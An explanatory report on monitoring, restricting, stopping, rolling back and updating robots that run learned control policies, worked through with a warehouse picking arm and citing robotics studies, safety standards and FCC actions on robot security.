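# Rollback, disablement and post-deployment monitoring of robots with learned control policies

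## What is approved when a learned robot is released, and what can change afterwards

Some robots now run on learned policies, which are control programs that engineers train from data to turn sensor readings into robot actions. Before such a robot starts work, a company or public authority approves it, with a specific software version, to operate under stated conditions. These conditions make up the robot's operating domain, meaning the places, tasks, weather, speeds and people that the approval covers. The tests behind an approval are limited, and the robot may stay in service for years and meet situations that nobody tested. Post-deployment monitoring means watching robots at work for signs that the grounds for approval have weakened. If they have, the people in charge can narrow what the robot does, stop it, return it to an earlier version or take the product out of use. The same problem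 arises with factory arms, humanoids, laboratory manipulators and robotaxis.

### How a learned policy differs from programmed control

A robot arm in a warehouse might move items from plastic totes to order boxes, beside a packing bench where people walk past and sometimes reach into the same totes. An engineer could program it conventionally, with instructions to move to a given position, close the gripper, and try again if the force sensor reads too low. A colleague could then read the program, find the line that governs each movement, and list the lines that changed in a new version.

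To build a learned policy, engineers typically record people performing the task, often by steering the arm remotely, and then adjust the weights of a neural network until its outputs match the recordings. The network takes in camera images and joint positions, often with a written instruction, and outputs the next short stretch of movement. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) tested policies with about 2 million to 7 billion weights. No line in a file of these weights determines how the arm approaches a particular object, such as a shampoo bottle. Retraining can change most of the weights at once, and comparing the old and new files doesn't show a reviewer what the arm will do differently.

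So engineers run the arm many times and count its successes, but a small number of trials leaves wide uncertainty about the true success rate. According to *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026), 20 successes in 20 trials leave a lower limit of 83.2% on that rate, at 95% confidence. An arm with a perfect record over 20 test picks may therefore fail at up to about one item in six. By a similar calculation, supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 picks takes about 3,000 picks without a failure. Comparing two versions also takes many trials, roughly 356 of each to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Researchers often run far fewer. The simulation benchmark *RoboLab* (2026) uses 10 trials per task, which leaves a margin of about 30 percentage points either way when success is near 50%. These figures assume independent trials, and trials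 on one bench with one operator may not be independent. The figures also apply only to the conditions tested.

A learned policy can also fail when all of the robot's parts are working. A conventional fault usually leaves a trace, such as a stalled motor or a dead sensor. A neural network, however, returns a command for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data. If the command is wrong, the motors still carry it out accurately, so the gripper may close on empty air while the diagnostics report no fault.

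### What the approval covers

For the warehouse arm, a useful approval record would fix at least the following.

| Part | What the record fixes |
|---|---|
| Policy weights | One exact file, with a checksum to identify it |
| Cameras | Model, mounting position, exposure settings, and the calibration of each arm's own cameras |
| Gripper | Finger type, pad material, maximum grip force, permitted wear |
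| Controller settings | Speed and force limits, firmware, and the conversion of network outputs into movements |
| Site | Bench layout, lighting, and how close people may come at each speed |
| Tasks | Item sizes and weights, packaging types, picking from totes only |

Approval covers the whole combination of components. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) adds image preprocessing and the software that links the components to this combination, and warns against copying calibration values from one machine to another just because their parts have the same name.

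The conversion of network outputs is easy to overlook. Many networks put out a scaled number for each direction of movement, and a small table turns it into a physical distance:

movement = low + z × (high − low)

Here z is the network's output, and low and high are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in a training dataset. Suppose the correct table for the arm runs from −2 cm to +2 cm. An output of 0.75 then moves the gripper 1 cm. With a table from a sister dataset that runs from −4 cm to +4 cm, the same output moves it 2 cm. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, measured what such a mix-up can do by replaying recorded demonstrations in a simulator. All 28 replays of one task set succeeded with the correct table, but only 2 did with a plausible wrong one. The replays used neither a network to choose actions nor a physical robot, so they don't estimate accidents in service,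 but they do show that approving only the weights file does not determine how the robot will move. As a general rule, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats a change to any safety-relevant component as creating a new unit, which someone must assess against the approved configuration and operating domain.

### Four kinds of change after release

The most visible change is a policy update. The manufacturer retrains the network on new picks and ships new weights, so the old trial record describes a program that is no longer in use. A new round of 50 trials will reveal a collapse in the success rate but, given the numbers above, will usually miss a drop from 70% to 60%. The Shanghai team also point out that a better average for the whole fleet may hide a regression on one gripper revision. Changing how often the policy issues commands, or how many past images it receives, also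 alters the system that the trials measured, even if the weights stay the same.

Changes caused by wear are harder to notice. During training, a policy learns how the robot moves in response to commands, but that response drifts as gears loosen, motors heat up and joint sensors slip. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) tested the effect of adding constant offsets to the joints of two-armed robots on precise tasks such as inserting a tube. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, a type of policy that works from images and a written instruction.) With up to six attempts at each setting, the unmodified policy's average success rate fell from 88.8% to 7.5% when the arms deviated from their commands, and to 5.0% when the joint sensors had lost their zero point. In the sensor case, the joint readings look the same as in training, so only the cameras can reveal the error. The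 researchers chose these offsets, and the tasks tolerate little error, so the results do not measure how fast a real arm degrades. A more natural test in the same paper moved one policy to two uncalibrated workstations, where its success rate dropped from 95% to 70% on one and 10% on the other.

Sagar and Senanayake add motor heat, current limits and falling supply voltage, all of which can weaken or delay a movement without causing an immediate fault. They also cite the developers of the policy OpenVLA-OFT, who blamed a few worn joints for a sharp drop in performance on two-armed tasks within weeks. Robots do not always deteriorate that fast. At the automated test station in *AutoEval* (2025), one policy scored 39, 48 and 4 in three sets of 50 trials, and 40, 46 and 1 after more than two months of continued use. The station's developers partly credit software limits on joint effort for this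 stability. The station also rests its motors for 20 minutes every six hours, and a warehouse arm working double shifts may have neither safeguard.

A change in a robot's surroundings can make it fail even when nothing is defective. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm with no mirror, with an upright mirror and on a mirrored tabletop, keeping the policy weights, cameras and instructions the same. The policy π0.5 completed 31 of 40 trials without a mirror, 21 with the upright mirror and 11 on the mirrored tabletop. Because a mirror is also an obstacle, the team repeated some simulated trials with non-reflective panels of the same shape. In at least half of the failures specific to the mirror, the robot had touched neither mirror nor panel, which suggests that the reflections caused them. Few warehouses have mirrored benches, but shrink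 wrap and steel conveyors also reflect, and a supplier can switch to glossy packaging at any time. Liu and colleagues did not test these weaker reflections, so the size of their effect is unknown.

People also change how they use the robot. Before Christmas, the site manager raises the arm's speed and sends it heavier items, and the packers learn to free stuck items by hand while the arm is still moving. The approval rested on assumptions about how close people come to the arm, how often they do so, and how hard it could hit them. The arm may still pick as well as before, but its success rate doesn't measure any of these things.

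Any of these changes can cause more missed picks, but the remedies differ. A loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, while repeated failure on a new package may justify more training if every sensor is working properly. The Shanghai team warn that retraining after every deviation risks teaching the model to compensate for a deteriorating machine.

### Four responses, from mild to severe

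Restriction narrows the operating domain while the robot stays in service. The arm might move more slowly, keep to the half of its workspace away from the walkway, or stop lifting heavy items. Software can impose such limits within a fraction of a second if engineers have built them in. A shift supervisor can impose them in minutes, and the manufacturer can impose them at every site by remote update. Restriction does not fix the underlying fault. It also depends on someone having set the limits correctly, because the robot still runs the same policy on worn joints within them.

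Disablement removes permission to act from one function, one robot or a whole fleet. Anyone near a robot can disable it by pressing the emergency stop, and a protective sensor can do so automatically. The operator or manufacturer can disable a fleet over the network, but this takes longer and doesn't reach robots that are offline. Designers must also choose the exit state, the condition the robot should reach once disabled. Cutting power immediately may make a loaded arm drop its item or a balancing humanoid fall, so machinery standards categorize stops by how and when the power goes off. Disablement gives people time to respond but doesn't repair anything. While a robot is disabled, orders pile up, and someone may climb into its work area to clear the jam.

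Rollback replaces the running version with an earlier approved one. It usually follows a disablement and goes further, abandoning the new version instead of suspending it. In *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing successive robot policies, software recommends whether to deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data, and a human operator confirms the step. Switching files may take minutes, but checking calibration and running physical acceptance trials before the arm returns to work can take much longer. Some firmware cannot be returned to an earlier version at all.

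Rollback works well for a bad update but poorly for wear or a changed site, because the older version will face the same conditions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades that had passed their checks but encountered sensor noise, actuator delay or unfamiliar conditions after activation. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, and task success recovered only partly. Rollback also does not reverse physical harm. The Shanghai team wrote of a laboratory robot that "a spilled sample remains lost after rollback."

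Withdrawal takes the product out of use. The manufacturer can order it, as can a public authority with the legal power to do so. Someone must then identify which configurations have the defect, find the owners, and arrange repair or return. This may take weeks or months, and units that have changed owners may never be returned. Withdrawal is too slow to protect a packer from an arm that is already moving, so a faster measure is needed in the meantime.

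### Writing a trigger for the warehouse arm

A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that requires a person or the software to act. Otherwise, a supervisor with late orders to fill will have to decide whether to act. The trigger below uses illustrative figures. It assumes that the arm lifted its gripper empty in 1% of picks during approval testing and that it makes about 500 picks an hour.

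| Part of the trigger | Entry for the arm |
|---|---|
| Signal | Empty lifts: the gripper closes and rises, and the wrist force sensor registers no item |
| Threshold | 15 or more |
| Time window | Each block of 500 picks, about one hour |
| Action | Software disables picking. The arm sets down anything it holds, parks away from the walkway and applies its brakes |
| Person responsible | The automation lead on shift, by name, with a named deputy |
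| Condition for return to service | A written cause, a passed calibration check, and 500 supervised picks with nobody in reach and at most 8 empty lifts |

Empty lifts are a better signal of problems than completed orders because a robot can miss, try again and still finish the order. When Liu and colleagues tested one policy on a mirrored tabletop in simulation, its task success stayed at 33.3%, but the share of trials with an empty lift rose from 13.3% to 26.7%. Each condition had only 15 trials.

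The threshold and window have to be chosen together. If the true rate of empty lifts stays at 1%, about one block in 5,000 will contain 15 or more by chance. If the rate climbs to 4%, about nine blocks in ten will set off the trigger. A shorter window would react sooner but cause more unnecessary stops. The return condition is chosen in the same way, and an arm with a true rate of 3% would pass it only about one time in thirty. Without a return condition, the arm goes back to work when somebody needs it, whether or not its rate of empty lifts has fallen.

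An hour is far too long to wait if the arm could hit someone's hand. The arm therefore also needs a trigger that disables it immediately after a single contact above the force limit. A runtime monitor, software that tracks the policy during a task and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, might act even earlier. Over a longer period, the manufacturer can pool fleet telemetry (the logs, sensor records, interventions and incident reports from deployed robots) to find faults too rare to notice at one site. Rollback can also have a numerical trigger. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tests a rule that restores the previous version when performance falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. This rule can react only after the weaker version has gone into service.

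Naming who must act does not settle who is responsible for the residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures. The Shanghai team says the model developer should document limits and versions, the integrator who installs the system should validate the operating limits, and the operator should maintain the safeguards. The team adds that these engineering duties do not themselves determine legal liability.

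### Four views of what should protect people

There are four views of where the main protection should lie once the arm is at work. The first keeps the policy fixed and relies on an independent stop, separate equipment that halts the arm whatever the policy commands. The second, held by those who expect frequent updates, relies on a promotion gate, a test that each new version must pass before it replaces the running one, and keeps the old version ready to return. The third starts from a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It monitors the claims in that argument through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. If a threshold is breached, a claim may be false. The fourth holds that a company under commercial pressure should not be the only judge of its own robot, and that outside authorities should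 have the power to restrict or withdraw it.

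## Keep the policy fixed and rely on an independent stop

Engineers who design factory machinery usually separate the equipment that does the work from the equipment that protects people. Advocates of an independent stop do the same for robots with learned policies. They assume that even a fixed policy may command any movement at any moment, so they rely on separate devices to limit the robot's speed, keep it out of certain areas or stop it.

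### The case for distrusting a tested policy

Trials can prove very little about rare failures. Machinery designers often aim for a safety function that fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. To show this for a learned policy by running it, a team would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years on one arm, and would have to start again after every retraining. Designers of a conventional stop circuit don't need such a trial because they can analyze the circuit part by part, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. The circuit has few parts, manufacturers publish failure rates for them, and an engineer can work out what happens when each one fails.

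The designer can also calculate the protection without knowing anything about the policy. Suppose a laser scanner watches the floor around the warehouse arm, and someone walks toward it at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that safety standards assume. The scanner and controller take 0.1 s to react. The arm is moving at 1 m/s and needs another 0.3 s to stop. The scanner must then detect the person at a distance of at least

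1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.89 m

The required distance is the sum of how far the person walks before the arm stops, how far the arm travels before it starts braking, and how far it travels while braking. An integrator would add a margin for sensor error and outstretched hands. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s and stops in 0.1 s, the distance falls to about 0.36 m. The distance doesn't depend on the policy's success rate. Reflections from a mirrored bench may make the policy reach for the wrong place, but the required distance stays the same, provided the integrator has checked that they don't also cause scanner errors.

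Freezing the policy is useful even when the safeguards work whatever the policy commands, because they cover only the hazards that someone listed, for the tasks and habits of movement that someone observed. A robot with a retrained policy might swing over the walkway more often, or hold a box cutter by the wrong end. Freezing the weights keeps the robot's behavior close to what the assessors saw. It also helps with diagnosis. If misses rise while the weights stay the same, the cause must be the hardware, the site or the way people use the robot.

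Critics say this approach belongs in fenced factories. NVIDIA, which sells the AI-driven alternative, claimed when announcing its Halos safety platform for robots that traditional safety "can not work anymore" as robots leave their cages and spaces become less structured. That claim is too sweeping, since a scanner and a brake work in an open warehouse as well as in a cage. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) makes a narrower, more convincing objection. It says that functional safety, the discipline of making protective functions work despite faults, may not fully address AI systems that behave unpredictably without any fault, and it wants safety work to cover such behavior too. For example, an arm can put a leaking bottle of bleach into a box of food while staying within every speed and force limit, and a certified stop designed to protect people from a moving machine would not prevent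 that.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Effect on the warehouse arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Brakes clamp, and the arm may leave its planned path as it halts |
| 1 | Stays on while the motors slow the machine, then goes off | The arm slows under control, and the brakes then hold it |
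| 2 | Stays on during and after the stop | The motors hold the arm still, ready to resume |

The categories differ in what equipment must keep working, and they do not run from mild to severe. Category 0 relies on the least equipment, so it is the natural choice when the controller may have failed. Category 1 gives a gentler stop but needs the drives to work for a little longer. Category 2 saves time when people approach the arm often, but a drive fault could set the arm moving again, so a separate safety function has to watch for movement and cut the power if it detects any.

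A person triggers an emergency stop with the red button, and it must be category 0 or 1. A protective stop is usually triggered by a device such as the laser scanner, and it may be category 2 if something monitors the standstill. For the packing bench, a sensible design would use category 2 when a packer reaches into a tote, category 1 when someone steps inside the 0.89 m boundary, and category 0 if the arm fails to slow down as commanded.

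### How reliable the stop has to be

A stop function can fail. ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related parts of control systems, grades these functions from a to e by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 hours |
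| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million hours |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million hours |

The level a function needs depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. The warehouse arm could break a finger, which counts as a serious injury, and packers reach into its totes all day. Its stop therefore needs level d if the arm moves slowly enough for them to pull back, and level e if it doesn't. To reach level d, designers typically use two channels that check each other, so that a single broken wire or welded contact does not disable the stop. They must also follow a disciplined process for any software in the function, because failure rates for parts don't account for programming errors.

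ISO 10218 applies these tools to industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who install robots in a workplace. The 2025 edition spells out functional-safety requirements that the 2011 edition left partly implicit. It also incorporates an earlier technical specification on people and robots sharing a workspace, which includes limits on how hard a robot may press or strike different parts of the body. It adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. The integrator has to assess the whole application, including the gripper and the item it holds, so an arm that is acceptable for handling shampoo bottles may not be acceptable for handling kitchen knives.

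Performance level d means that the stop will very probably work when something triggers it, but not that the scanner covers the right area, that 0.89 m is the right distance, or that stopping is the right thing to do.

### The Simplex arrangement

A plain protective stop reacts to where people are. A more refined design, which control engineers call Simplex, checks the policy's commands before the motors carry them out. It combines an unverified controller that performs well, a simpler fallback that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them. For the warehouse arm, each control cycle might run as follows.

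1. The policy proposes a movement for the next 0.02 s.
2. A small checking program calculates the worst position and speed the arm could reach by carrying out that movement.
3. The program tests whether the fallback could still stop the arm inside its permitted workspace from there.
4. If it could, the movement goes to the motors. If it could not, the fallback takes over and brakes.
5. The policy gets control back only when the arm has come to rest and a written return condition holds.

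Take an arm moving at speed v toward the edge of its workspace. With a control interval t and a guaranteed braking rate a, the rule passes a command to continue at that speed only if the remaining distance is at least

v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

At 1 m/s, with an interval of 0.02 s and braking of 5 m/s², the arm needs 0.12 m to stop. If the arm starts in a state that the fallback can handle, every cycle either ends in another such state or hands control to the fallback, so the arm never crosses the edge. The proof holds for any policy, including one that sends random commands.

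The guarantee depends on the braking rate, however. If worn brakes or a heavier item halve that rate to 2.5 m/s², the arm needs 0.20 m to stop after the fallback takes over but has only 0.10 m left, so it overshoots the edge by 0.10 m. The wear that degrades a learned policy can therefore also break the guarantee that was meant to hold regardless of the policy's quality, and freezing the weights does not prevent this. Someone has to measure stopping distances regularly for as long as the robot is in use. The position sensors also need regular checks, because a joint sensor that has lost its zero point gives the checking program the same wrong position it gives the policy.

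The fallback also has to be simple enough to verify. An arm with brakes has such a fallback, but some other robots need difficult control to respond safely when something goes wrong.

### When stopping causes the harm

A balancing humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture, so a category 0 stop makes it collapse. A 60 kg humanoid falling from standing releases close to 500 joules, about as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from ten meters, and it may land on the person who pressed the button. A category 1 stop only delays the fall, unless the controlled phase lasts long enough for the robot to sit or kneel. A category 2 stop keeps the robot upright by leaving the motors live and the balance software running, but that software may be the part that failed.

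The hardest part of building an independent stop for a humanoid robot is the fallback controller, which has to balance, step and lower a heavy body from whatever posture the policy left it in, possibly with a crate in its hands and a weakened knee. This controller is far more complex than a relay and a brake, and it shares motors, battery and joint sensors with the policy it protects against. Engineers can still separate the two programs and test the fallback much more heavily, but it won't be as independent of the policy as a power cut is on a bolted-down arm.

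An international standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, is in preparation. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US-based Association for Advancing Automation, told a humanoid conference in early 2026 that it would cover "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots. The drafters chose this category because the industry could not agree on what a humanoid is. It includes two-legged robots, four-legged robots and balancing wheeled machines, all of which may fall over when they lose power. The drafters are also trying to avoid overlap with ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 13482, on service robots. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Publication is expected around May 2028 under a 36-month schedule, which Franklin calls fast for a standard. Until then, companies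 that use humanoids have to show that the robots are safe using their own risk assessments and standards written mostly for machines that stay upright when the power fails.

Stopping can also be unsafe for robots that cannot fall over. The warehouse arm's brakes hold its joints, but a vacuum gripper loses its grip when the pump stops, unless it has a valve that keeps the vacuum. If the arm has pinned someone's hand against a tote, the brakes keep it pinned, so people nearby need a way to move the arm without power. A robotaxi that halts where it is may block a junction or an ambulance, as has happened in several cities. In all these cases, a safe outcome depends on when the robot stops.

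| Robot and moment | If the power goes at once | A better exit state |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arm lifting a bottle from a tote | The joints lock, but the gripper may let go | Bottle back in the tote, arm parked, brakes on |
| Laboratory manipulator pouring a reagent | The tilted flask keeps pouring | Flask upright on the bench, arm clear, brakes on |
| Humanoid carrying a crate | Robot and crate fall together | Crate on the floor, robot kneeling or seated, power off |
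| Robotaxi in a traffic lane | The car comes to rest in the lane | Car outside the traffic lanes, parking brake on |

The robot needs time to reach these better states, from about a second for the arm to perhaps a minute for the robotaxi, and its sensors and motors must work throughout. If a person is already within reach of a moving arm, or the motors are faulty, stopping immediately may still do less harm. The approval record should therefore list an exit state for each stage of the task and a cruder one for when the robot cannot reach the first.

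### Testing whether the robot gets there

*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), published by the trade magazine Automation World in November, proposes a way to define and test exit states for industrial robots. Gill-Lakhowal starts from the observation that a robot halted partway through a physical action may create a new danger. Factories already have some of the needed definitions. PackML, a common scheme for packaging machines, and ISA-88, the standard for batch processes, both distinguish orderly stops from aborts, and many valves have a set position for power failures. He advises teams to check whether these exits cover everything a robot does, since their designers had more predictable machines in mind.

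He also separates a loss of permission from a fault or a hazard, since an action can be safe but unauthorized. Suppose the manufacturer finds a defect and withdraws approval for the warehouse arm while it is slowly placing a bottle with nobody nearby. No protective stop would trip, but the arm has lost its permission, and it should probably finish placing the bottle and then park. If a packer's hand were in the tote, the arm should stop at once. A team with only an emergency stop will treat both situations alike, and will either drop bottles when there is no immediate hazard or hesitate to withdraw permission at all.

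Gill-Lakhowal proposes a test in which teams withdraw authorization at random points during operation and compare the robot's behavior with the approved exit plan. The team should record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had throughout the action. The delay is worth measuring on the machine because a command may pass through a cloud service, a site computer, a task planner and a motor controller before the robot slows down, and any of them may finish what it has queued.

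Withdrawals at random times can hit moments that no engineer thought to list, but hitting a brief one can take many attempts. At 500 picks an hour, one pick takes 7.2 s. If the bottle is half out of the gripper for 0.4 s of each pick, about 53 random withdrawals give a 95% chance of hitting that moment at least once. For a moment lasting 0.1 s, the number rises to about 215. A team would benefit from adding deliberate withdrawals at the points it already worries about, and from repeating the whole set with the heaviest permitted item and a robot near its service limit.

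### A shield that scored perfectly and did no work

A stop that triggers too readily can appear to work very well. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* reports such a case with the researchers' own shield, software that checks each action of a learned policy before the robot carries it out. They describe the shield as a coarser relative of Simplex because it filters actions and has no second controller to switch to. It capped speed, blocked outward movement near the edge of the workspace and limited the size of commanded movements, a setting labelled a force limit although it did not measure contact force. If the arm came near a keep-out zone, the shield replaced the entire action with zeros.

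The researchers ran each of six simulated tasks for 50 episodes with the shield on and 50 with it off. In both conditions they injected bursts of unsafe commands: excessive speed, movement toward the nearest boundary, and sudden downward pushes.

| Simulated task | Violations, shield off | Violations, shield on | Reduction | Success, off / on | Actions discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% |
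| Place | 9,165 | 70 | 99.2% | 0% / 0% | 97.9% |
| Stack | 10,072 | 0 | 100% | 0% / 0% | 99.8% |
| Nut assembly | 8,469 | 152 | 98.2% | 0% / 0% | 98.0% |
| Place several objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% |
| Two-arm peg insertion | 6,099 | 3,973 | 34.9% | 2.0% / 0% | 75.1% |

On the five single-arm tasks, the shield removed 98 to 100% of the violations by blocking nearly all of the policy's commands. It added less than 0.03 milliseconds per action. The keep-out zone was a 10 cm square in the middle of the table, which the software widened by 8 cm on each side, so the arm could hardly move without entering it. An earlier version blocked every action because it read the arm's position from a place where no other program stored it and defaulted to the center of the zone. The researchers fixed this error for the runs in the results table, but the badly placed zone alone still blocked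 nearly all movement.

Only the two-arm task had any success without the shield, and its 2.0% success rate was a single episode out of 50. A policy with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 50 episodes about 36% of the time even with no shield. Four of the other tasks ran on untrained policies, and the trained policy for stacking never succeeded even with the shield off. So the fall from 2.0% to zero is almost no evidence that the shield ruined performance. The share of discarded actions is much better evidence, because a robot has little chance of finishing a task when the software replaces its commands with zeros on 75 to 100% of steps.

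On the two-arm task, the shield also failed as protection. It checked the position of only one arm, so the other could cross the boundary freely, and it ignored forces between the arms. A stop function for a two-armed robot or a humanoid has to monitor every limb that can hurt someone.

None of this tells against a certified stop, which would have gone through much stricter checks than a research program in a simulator. The flaw lay in how the researchers first judged the shield. They counted violations, blocked actions and computing time, and they left out whether the robot finished its task. Any device that keeps a robot still will do well on such a measure. (The paper's tests of a promotion gate and of rollback ran without the shield, so these faults do not touch them.)

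The researchers suggest two simple checks that would have exposed the faults. One is running a movement known to be good to confirm that the shield lets it through, and the other is confirming that the position the shield uses matches the robot's real position. For the warehouse arm, an acceptance test should also send unsafe commands to every limb and compare completed picks with the shield on and off. The comparison needs a policy that usually succeeds. If the arm completes nine picks in ten without the shield, ten trials will reveal a shield that blocks everything, but finding a shield that spoils one pick in ten will take hundreds.

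Completion also affects safety, because workers tape over the sensor or wedge the gate open when a protective device stops a machine many times a day for no visible reason. ISO 14119, the machinery standard on interlocks for guards, directs designers to consider what would tempt people to defeat them. If a packer bypasses an oversensitive scanner, the scanner cannot protect them when the arm does malfunction.

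### Stopping a robot from far away

The safeguards described so far sit on or near the robot. A manufacturer that discovers a defect affecting a thousand robots also wants to disable them over a network, and there are two basic designs for this. In the first, a robot works until it receives a stop command, so a robot that is offline keeps working. In the second, a robot works only while it keeps receiving fresh permission, often as a short signed message every second or so, and goes to its exit state when the messages stop. This design disables offline robots too, but every network failure also stops the robots.

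Suppose each robot expects a message every second and stops after missing three in a row. If the network randomly loses 1% of messages, a fleet of 1,000 robots will make about 86 needless stops a day. Waiting for five missing messages reduces this to less than one needless stop every 100 days, but a robot may then continue for five seconds after its permission has ended. An arm moving at 1 m/s could travel 5 m in that time. Real networks also lose messages in long bursts, so a failed router could send every robot in a building to its exit state at once. Doing this to a fleet of humanoids on a staircase or robotaxis on a bridge could be worse than the defect. Remote disablement is therefore useful against dangers that develop over minutes or days, but it cannot replace the scanner beside the arm.

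The stop command is also a security risk, because an intruder who can send it can halt a warehouse or stop a humanoid in mid-step without controlling its movements. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* warns more generally that linking factory safety systems to company IT networks creates new cybersecurity risks. One protection is to let network commands revoke a robot's permission to run but never restore it, so that someone must be at the robot to restart it. The robot should follow onboard instructions for reaching a safe state, so that a false command causes lost work instead of a fall. A fleet-wide stop might require approval from two people. No remote message should be able to raise a speed limit or cancel a local emergency stop.

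US policy gives some evidence that the concern is practical. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-produced mobile robots, including humanoids, from the authorization they generally need for sale in the United States. According to the public notice from the FCC (2026), the security determination behind the decision concluded that hostile actors could use data collected by such robots "to remotely commandeer the robots", and that network attacks could manipulate their physical operation. Already authorized models can stay on sale, and the decision does not affect robots that people already own, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026).

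The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) describes the incidents that the agencies relied on. Researchers found a chain of Bluetooth flaws in four robot models from the Chinese maker Unitree, including its G1 and H1 humanoids, that gave them full control of the onboard computer. An attack using these flaws could spread from one robot to others nearby. Another flaw let anyone with the right access key take complete remote control of an older Unitree quadruped through a cloud service. Separately, a researcher could access camera feeds, audio and floor plans from thousands of household robots, as many as 7,000 according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

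The ban is poor evidence of how often robots in use are attacked, because the FCC's documents identify no confirmed campaign of such attacks and the determination also rests on economic security and supply chains. The ban exempts fixed industrial arms like the one in the warehouse, but the exemption isn't evidence of how secure they are. The Unitree findings are stronger evidence, because researchers demonstrated them on working machines. They also support the case for independent hardware. An intruder with full control of the main computer can switch off any stop that runs as a program on it, but cannot reach a separate circuit that takes no commands from that computer.

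A manufacturer, as well as an intruder, might misuse the command. On the same day, the FCC listed foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. The Hacker News notes that the agencies cited a foreign manufacturer that had remotely disabled inverters after a dispute with a US distributor. The shutdown function presumably worked as built, but the buyers had no say in when the manufacturer used it. A warehouse operator that depends on robots with a remote stop would want its contract to name who may send the command and for what reasons, and to require that the robots reach their exit state first.

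Security flaws also limit how long a team can leave a robot's software unchanged. Until at least January 2029, an FCC waiver lets manufacturers keep patching robots that the agency had already authorized. A team can keep the same policy weights for years, but it has to update the software that receives stop commands whenever someone finds a way to forge one. Each patch may alter timing or the path from the command to the motors, so the team has to repeat the withdrawal tests before the robot goes back to work.

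## Test every new version and keep a way back

A robot that needs security patches can't keep all its software unchanged, and engineers who favor frequent updates argue that its learned policy should change too. They want to manage policies the way web companies manage their programs, a practice called release engineering. Each candidate (a newly trained version not yet in service) must pass a check known as a promotion gate. Engineers then run it on a few robots before installing it on the rest, and they keep the old version ready to restore.

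### The cost of never updating

Suppose the warehouse arm squeezes soft pouches too hard and bursts one in 200. The manufacturer learns of this in the first month, records people handling pouches gently, and trains a version that bursts far fewer. Keeping the approved version would mean accepting a known fault on every arm for as long as the product is in use. An independent stop doesn't prevent such faults. Wear or new packaging can also make even a frozen policy perform worse.

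A robot may also have several learned skills that need updating at different times. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* gives the examples of a grasping model that needs retraining for a new gripper and a navigation system that needs retraining when a site's map changes. A company that saves these changes for one large release will struggle to tell which one caused a new fault, and the release will be harder to reverse than a small one.

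The main drawback of updating is that a year of safe picks by version 12 is poor evidence that version 13 is safe. Supporters of frequent updates accept this, and try to gather new evidence quickly and on a small scale before the new version works near many people.

### From the test bench to the whole fleet

Testing starts offline, where the new version cannot affect a working robot. *Governed Capability Evolution* describes four checks for this stage. Engineers confirm that the robot's other software can still call the new version with the same inputs, and that the site's safety rules cover everything the new version may do. They compare its behavior with the old version's, counting retries, timeouts and near-violations as well as successes. Finally, they check that the robot can still recover if the new version fails.

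It is easy to forget to check that recovery still works after an upgrade. The paper gives the example of a new grasping version that grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check before the gripper closes. Each grasp stays below the hard force limit and the robot works faster, so the new version would do better in an ordinary performance test. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, so installing the new version would have impaired the ability to roll back.

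A candidate that passes offline tests can move to shadow running. The old version controls the arm while the candidate receives the live camera images and joint readings, and software records the movements the candidate would have made. This exposes the candidate to real lighting, packaging and delays without letting it touch anything. In the paper's simulated tests, shadow running revealed 40% of the faults found before activation. Isolated testing revealed the other 60% but missed every case in which a candidate retried erratically.

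However, shadow running doesn't show how the candidate would respond to the results of its own movements. If it would have gripped a bottle 2 cm too far left, the next image still shows the old version's correct grip. Learned policies often fail because small errors build on one another, and a shadow run interrupts that process at every step. Engineers can simulate the candidate's movements alongside the shadow run, but the results then depend on how well the simulator models contact and slipping.

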